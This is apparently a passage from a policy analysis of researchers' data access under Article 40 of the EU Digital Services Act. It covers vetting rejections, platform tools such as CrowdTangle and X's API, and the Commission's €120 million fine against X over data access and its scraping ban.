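*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) contains notes on a keynote that Katrin Weller of the German social science institute GESIS gave in Hamburg on 16 September, four months after the Commission's count. Weller reported that coordinators reviewed applications very closely and put researchers through several rounds of questions, but had still approved none. AlgorithmWatch's request was among those not approved.

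More services have since become open to requests. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. Bruns called this classification odd, but the DSA has no separate category for AI services. AlgorithmWatch could now ask OpenAI for the kind of data it had wanted from Microsoft in 2024.

### Why researchers are still waiting

In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) give the most detailed public account of a rejection. Their team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar, from two Dutch universities, wanted TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. Two members had taken part in a European Research Council pilot on Article 40. The team applied through the Dutch coordinator on the day the portal opened, and on 19 February 2026 Coimisiún na Meán told them they had failed five of the seven conditions.

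The regulator found that the three researchers, who all worked at universities, had not proved their affiliation because their documents were in a language it does not accept. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* states that the regulator assesses documents only in English or Irish. The team had also provided too little information about its independence from commercial interests, its security measures, its need for the data and the time frames, and how it would publish results without compromising data protection. A day after the rejection, MLex's *Irish regulator clarifies application process for DSA researcher data access* (2026) reported that Coimisiún na Meán had published guidance for applicants.

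Many researchers see a more basic problem in having to specify data they cannot see. Seiling, Iglesias Keller and colleagues identified this difficulty in *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* (2025), before the portal opened. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU’s Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* calls it a "data standoff" and lists it among the concerns the delegated act left unresolved. The catalogues should help, but Weller found them "highly superficial".

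*Seeing in the dark* argues that coordinators should accept broad requests, because researchers who do not know how a platform works cannot predict exactly what data they will need. This makes sense for exploratory research, but the broader a request is, the harder it is to justify every part of it as necessary, and the more damage a leak could do. In the TikTok case, the justification for the data was only one of five failings, and a perfect data catalogue would not have fixed the other four. Although this is only one case, it suggests that ignorance of what platforms hold is not the main obstacle at this stage.

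The law also doesn't define "data". Annabell examined ten submissions from companies on the draft delegated act, covering 15 of the 25 services designated at the time, and found that they tried to narrow the term in different ways. Amazon and Booking.com wanted it to mean only raw quantitative datasets, while X objected to giving access to raw data. Meta argued that companies should not have to create new data for researchers. Meta's point is the most reasonable of these, since Article 40 lets platforms object that they do not have the data. But a company could use it as an easy excuse when it has all the underlying records and only needs to count them, which may be true of Google and AlgorithmWatch's request.

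The companies' narrower definitions are hard to reconcile with recital 13, which covers moderation systems and records of changes as well as numbers. But a recital cannot settle the question, and the companies' catalogues already differ. TikTok, Amazon and Temu list mostly quantitative measures, while Zalando includes A/B tests and moderation documents. Annabell warns that qualitative researchers could lose out if the narrower view becomes standard. So far this mainly affects people preparing applications, but it will matter more once coordinators start sending requests to platforms.

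Data protection is currently a heavier burden, and it falls on researchers. Recital 30 confirms that platforms can rely on Article 40(4) as their legal basis for sharing personal data. But researchers need their own legal basis for using it and must show that they have assessed the risks. Weller told the Hamburg audience that researchers also had to follow the ISO 27001 and 27002 information security standards, which the delegated regulation does not mention. Goanta and Iamnitchi had used the kind of security plan that had won them research grants. They concluded that Article 40 applications are legal proceedings and that researchers should involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start.

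They nevertheless defended strict vetting because the data can be sensitive. A small non-profit, or a university without spare legal staff, will find their advice harder to follow. Pierri, Araujo and colleagues (2025), in *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*, describe a vicious circle in which researchers need data to win grants, but need grants to pay for the time and legal help that an application requires. They propose standard categories of data and standard agreements, so that each team does not have to start from scratch.

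Regulators are also short of resources. Seiling and colleagues warned that Coimisiún na Meán could become a bottleneck because most very large platforms have their EU seat in Ireland. CDT Europe (2024) had asked the Commission to give coordinators more time to respond to applications. Forty-nine applications in less than seven months is about seven a month across the EU, which should be manageable if they are complete. The workload is larger if each one takes several rounds of questions and most go to the same authority. Better applications and clearer guidance would therefore also save staff time. Coordinators told the Commission's May roundtable that they were working on joint guidance.

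At the same meeting, platforms affirmed their willingness to cooperate. But in Pierri and colleagues' own meetings with companies, some representatives had preferred that researchers propose hypotheses and the platform test them, and others had alluded to legal action against researchers and NGOs. Letting the platform run the tests would leave it in control of the evidence. Pierri and colleagues point to a collaboration between Meta and about two dozen academics that did not reveal temporary changes to the algorithm around the 2020 US election. Its results therefore made Meta's platforms look better at limiting misinformation than they normally were.

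Platforms also have a more serious concern about liability. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, complained in its *Feedback on the draft delegated act on data access for researchers* (2024) that the draft did not say who would be responsible if researchers misused data or suffered a breach. The final text requires detailed security measures but contains no liability rules. Weller was less sympathetic, noting that the platforms that call their data too sensitive for researchers regularly sell it.

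de Vreese and Tromble, in *Moving targets, moving politics*, interpret the friction over Article 40, including foot-dragging by platforms, as a sign that binding regulation has begun to affect powerful companies. Poor catalogues are one example of such friction. But platforms cannot be directly responsible for the lack of approvals, because coordinators decide on applications before a platform has to hand anything over. As of September 2026, no application had reached the stage at which a platform could ask for an amendment.

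## Disputes with platforms over public data

The right to public data took effect in August 2023 for the first very large platforms, much earlier than the right to non-public data. No coordinator is involved, so each company decides who qualifies. By 2023 Meta and Twitter were already withdrawing tools that researchers relied on.

### CrowdTangle and the Twitter API

CrowdTangle, which Facebook owned, let academics, journalists and campaigners search public posts on Facebook and Instagram and track how they spread. Researchers used it to follow misleading claims about vaccines and to study the tactics of Russian state media. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Facebook’s gutting of CrowdTangle*, executives turned against the tool around the time of the 2020 US presidential election. Kevin Roose of the New York Times was using CrowdTangle data to show that far-right commentators produced some of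 the posts that drew the most reactions on Facebook. The company preferred to publish figures on reach, the number of people who see a post. That preference was reasonable, since a small but enthusiastic audience can leave many comments, but Facebook did not give outsiders the data to check its figures.

In January 2022 Facebook reportedly stopped admitting new users to CrowdTangle, citing a lack of staff. Existing users complained of frequent bugs and said the tool had not been updated in 16 months. AlgorithmWatch found the timing odd because the DSA would soon require a similar tool. It suspected that Facebook wanted to shut out journalists, whom the law does not name. Meta closed CrowdTangle in August 2024. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, is open to researchers at academic and non-profit institutions, which leaves out most newsrooms.

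Twitter had been more generous. Its Academic API gave thousands of researchers free access to as many as 10 million posts a month. In spring 2023 the company, which Elon Musk had bought and soon renamed X, ended the programme and told researchers to use its commercial tiers. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) gives the prices and limits:

| Access | Price per month | Posts per month |
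|---|---|---|
| Academic API, until spring 2023 | Free | 10 million |
| Free tier | Free | None |
| Basic tier | $100 | 10,000 |
| Pro tier | $5,000 | 1 million |

The Enterprise tier, for users who needed more, started at $42,000 a month. Users publish several hundred million posts a day on X, so a Basic subscription was useful for little more than planning a study. Between April and November 2023, researchers halted or cancelled more than a hundred projects, some of them EU-funded. Those who later regained access could not collect everything they had missed, because hate speech and disinformation often disappear from the platform within weeks.

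### Five recommendations on Article 40(12)

AlgorithmWatch, Mozilla and other groups responded with an open letter to the Commission and the platforms on 31 May 2023. In AlgorithmWatch's *DSA must empower public interest research with public data access*, the organisation explained that the state of CrowdTangle and Twitter's API showed the need for clear standards. More than 60 organisations signed the updated version, Mozilla's *Recommendations to the European Commission*. Brandon Silverman, a co-founder of CrowdTangle, signed it too. The letter has five recommendations:

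1. **Public data should be complete and include historical data.** Existing tools left out important information, such as key figures for Facebook's Reels videos and the labels that platforms attach to posts. The signatories wanted "publicly accessible" to cover everything a logged-in user can see. They also wanted each platform to list its public data, because interfaces change too often for outsiders to keep track.
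2. **Researchers should have several means of access.** An API is the minimum, but researchers also need scraping and data donation to check that the API's data is accurate.
3. **The terms should be fair.** Access should be free or nearly free, since high prices exclude poorer organisations, and should last at least three years. Platforms should approve a researcher or organisation once, not project by project, because exploratory research starts before anyone has a precise question. Rejected applicants should be able to appeal to an independent body.
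4. **Platforms should not hinder independent research.** Legal threats and measures against scraping had deterred researchers, although platforms might ignore marketers who used the same techniques. The signatories wanted Article 40(12) to protect researchers as a safe harbour.
5. **A wide range of researchers should get access.** Excluding people outside the EU would make international projects difficult, and journalists have often used public data to hold platforms to account.

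Paragraph 12 is vague enough to allow most of this. General approval fits the law least well, because researchers must show that their access to the data is necessary for their research and proportionate to its purpose. A platform can hardly assess that without knowing what the research is about. The request for three years' access has no clear basis in the text either, and this later mattered in the case against X.

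### The Commission's case against X

The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023, issued preliminary findings in July 2024 and fined the company €120 million on 5 December 2025, in the first non-compliance decision under the DSA. The data access breach accounted for €40 million of the fine. The case also concerned X's paid blue checkmarks, which misled users, and its poor archive of advertisements (Pingen, 2025, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*).

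That figure comes from Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*. Oliver Marsh is head of tech research at AlgorithmWatch, and LK Seiling coordinates a project that collects researchers' experiences with Article 40, so neither is a neutral observer. The Commission cited a survey by the two institutions that run Seiling's project, but it also drew on exchanges and interviews with more than 20 researchers and experts, and obtained X's internal checklists and records of individual applications.

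For the first ten weeks after the DSA began to apply to X, the company had no defined process for handling applications. It told the Commission that researchers could have bought API access or written to a general email address for questions about the EU. None of the researchers interviewed had known they could apply for free access. X introduced an application form on 9 November 2023 and received 143 applications by the end of the year, but approved none before 26 January 2024. By 8 May 2024 it had given access to only 12 researchers. According to Marsh and Seiling, its acceptance rate that month was 4.7%.

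The Commission identified four failings. First, X applied the eligibility conditions too strictly. Paragraph 12 covers researchers who use the data "solely" for research that contributes to understanding systemic risks in the EU. X took this to mean that every use of the data must contribute directly and exclusively to that purpose. The Commission replied that "solely" limits what researchers do with the data, not the scope of the whole project. On this reading, a researcher studying foreign interference in EU elections may also collect posts about elections elsewhere if the comparison helps.

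X was also strict with successful applicants. One told the Commission that they had designed their proposal, on misinformation in a particular context, to be "impossible for X to reject". X still asked three times for confirmation that the project would deal only with misinformation about elections.

X objected that the Commission had examined only four rejections in depth and had picked them because X's reasoning looked especially flawed. A sample chosen that way cannot show how often X wrongly rejected people, but the Commission could establish from X's own documents that the company applied two conditions that are not in Article 40(12). X told two applicants by email that it had rejected them because they were outside the EU, and staff had a checklist that required them to reject people without a suitable affiliation.

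X handled researchers' applications for data access badly. Only three employees worked on them, alongside other duties. Applicants sometimes waited more than a month for a reply, although X wanted answers to its own questions within two weeks. Most rejections used a template that named a condition without explaining how the applicant had failed to meet it. X did not monitor replies to these emails. The application form also asked about board members and "indirect" sources of funding. X had recently sued several of its critics, and two researchers worried that it was using the form to find out who funds the field.

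Thirdly, X granted too little access. Successful applicants got the Pro tier, which provided a tenth of the posts that the Academic API had, and X refused requests for more. It also limited access to about six months. One researcher asked for access until September 2026, when his project was due to end, but X gave it to him only until June 2024. In its final decision, the Commission found the quotas unlawful but did not find a breach on duration. X can therefore still offer periods much shorter than the three years the open letter asked for, and long-term studies remain difficult to plan.

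The fourth failing was X's ban on scraping, the kind of restriction that AlgorithmWatch had faced when it ended its Instagram study.

### Scraping and terms of service

X's terms of service prohibited scraping "in any form, for any purpose" without its written consent. The Commission said an API cannot replace independent collection because it does not let researchers test how a user's actions change the posts that X recommends, and because researchers need data from another source to check the API itself. The ban could stop research even if X never sued anyone, because university ethics boards and academic journals are reluctant to approve work that breaches a contract.

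X answered that its developer agreement, not its general terms, covered researchers who applied for access, and that it had legitimate reasons to prohibit indiscriminate scraping. The Commission considered this too unclear to protect researchers, since X had kept the ban without adding an exception. It concluded that a contractual ban on independent access was "in direct contradiction with Art. 40.12", as Marsh and Seiling reported, and told X to change its terms.

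The Commission based this on recital 98, since paragraph 12 does not mention terms of service. Its interpretation makes sense, because a right to use public data helps researchers little if a company can forbid the most common way of collecting it. But a court could give the recital less weight.

Researchers still have to meet the conditions on data security, funding and independence, but they do not have to ask for permission first, because waiting for an answer could itself cause undue delay. The decision removes much of the legal risk for eligible researchers. However, Marsh and Seiling pointed out that X can detect scrapers and block them, and a blocked researcher must then prove to X that they qualify.

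A decision like the Commission's on X would have strengthened AlgorithmWatch's case against Facebook, though AlgorithmWatch might still have lost. The Commission's example of testing recommendations is close to what the Instagram study did, but Facebook could argue that volunteers' feeds are not public data. The decision is also addressed only to X and its owners, and Meta could contest the same interpretation.

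### X's defence

X argued that it had been cautious because the law was unclear. The Commission had not yet adopted the delegated act, and the conditions for public data overlap with those for vetted researchers. X had some reason to want guidance, but the final act would not have provided much, since it does not regulate public data access. YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn did not have the act either, but were already offering researchers free access when the Commission issued its preliminary findings.

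X also argued that people posing as researchers might pass data to businesses or to hostile governments that wanted to manipulate an election. It said that public data could expose sensitive information, including posts users had since deleted, and give competitors a commercial advantage.

The argument about misuse is weak, because X sold the same data to anyone who paid and accepted its terms. A hostile government can afford $5,000 a month more easily than a doctoral student can. Deleted posts are a more serious problem, especially with scraping, because a researcher may still have a copy after the user removes the original. Paragraph 12 requires researchers to keep data secure and confidential, but if they scrape without asking, nobody checks their arrangements beforehand.

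X challenged the fine at the EU's General Court in February 2026. heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations* listed three cases, one from X and its holding company, one from X.AI Holdings and one from Musk. In a statement reproduced by Bitdefender, X complained of an "incomplete and superficial investigation", a "tortured interpretation" of its obligations and breaches of its right to defend itself.

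X had to propose a plan to comply with the Digital Services Act, and the European Commission accepted the plan in July 2026 (*Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). Under the plan, X will process researchers' applications faster, provide data free of charge and stop prohibiting eligible researchers from scraping. X has six months to make the changes and must then submit an external audit.

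The Commission accepted X's plan after clarifying several points that X must take into account, even though the Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national coordinators, had judged the plan insufficient a month earlier because of weaknesses in the audit. X had a form and a procedure from November 2023 and still turned away almost every applicant, so a useful audit would have to examine how X decides actual applications. The plan did not end the appeal, according to BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026).

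### The American charge of censorship

The full text of the decision became public on 28 January 2026, when Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee, political allies of X, published a partly redacted copy that they said they had obtained under subpoena. They called it the EU's "secret censorship decision". President Donald Trump had also called the fine censorship, and a few weeks later the State Department had announced sanctions on five people, including Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had defended limiting access to academics. ADF International, the legal advocacy group supporting X's appeal, calls the DSA a "censorship law" in *X challenges €120m fine under EU censorship law at top European court* (2026). The US government has since said that it will join Musk's challenge, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

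The committee's report also suggested that the EU was after X's "coveted" internal data. Marsh and Seiling replied that the case concerned only posts and figures already visible on the platform, which X was selling through its API. Paragraph 12 does not require a platform to delete or demote anything, so the censorship charge is hard to apply to this part of the fine.

Critics could argue, more indirectly, that research on disinformation may lead regulators to press platforms to remove lawful posts. But this is an objection to how regulators might use the evidence, and researchers could use the same data to show that a platform was removing too much.

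### Meta, TikTok and the pace of enforcement

In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data. Such findings are not final, and a company can respond to them or offer binding commitments to settle the case.

Both companies have since settled other parts of their cases. European Interest's *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on transparency in advertising* described commitments from December 2025 on TikTok's archive of advertisements, and listed researchers' access as a separate part of the proceedings. Under the commitments described in the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, announced on 30 November 2026, Facebook and Instagram must make it easier to report illegal posts and challenge moderation decisions. Neither settlement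 includes measures on researchers' access.

Even in the case that did reach a decision, enforcement has been slow. X's obligations began in August 2023, and it has until about January 2027 to carry out its plan, so researchers may have waited almost three and a half years for what the law required from the start. Meanwhile, elections and other events they wanted to study have passed. AlgorithmWatch's own attempts to get data from X for a study of non-consensual sexualisation failed. Marsh and Seiling welcomed the Commission's use of researchers' complaints in the decision, but also mentioned criticism that it gave researchers little feedback on those complaints.

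They expect platforms to adapt. A company that can no longer reject researchers for their location or affiliation may instead fault their data protection or independence, which are legitimate conditions and harder for an outsider to assess. It is also unclear where a researcher should challenge an unfounded rejection. The open letter asked for an independent appeal body, but paragraph 12 does not create one.

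Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin non-profit that signed the letter, went to court in Berlin to get election data from X. A German ruling does not bind courts in other member states. In a survey of the law updated in October 2026, Steve Peers, a law professor at Royal Holloway, University of London, wrote that it was not yet clear from the case law whether individuals can sue very large platforms for breaching the DSA.
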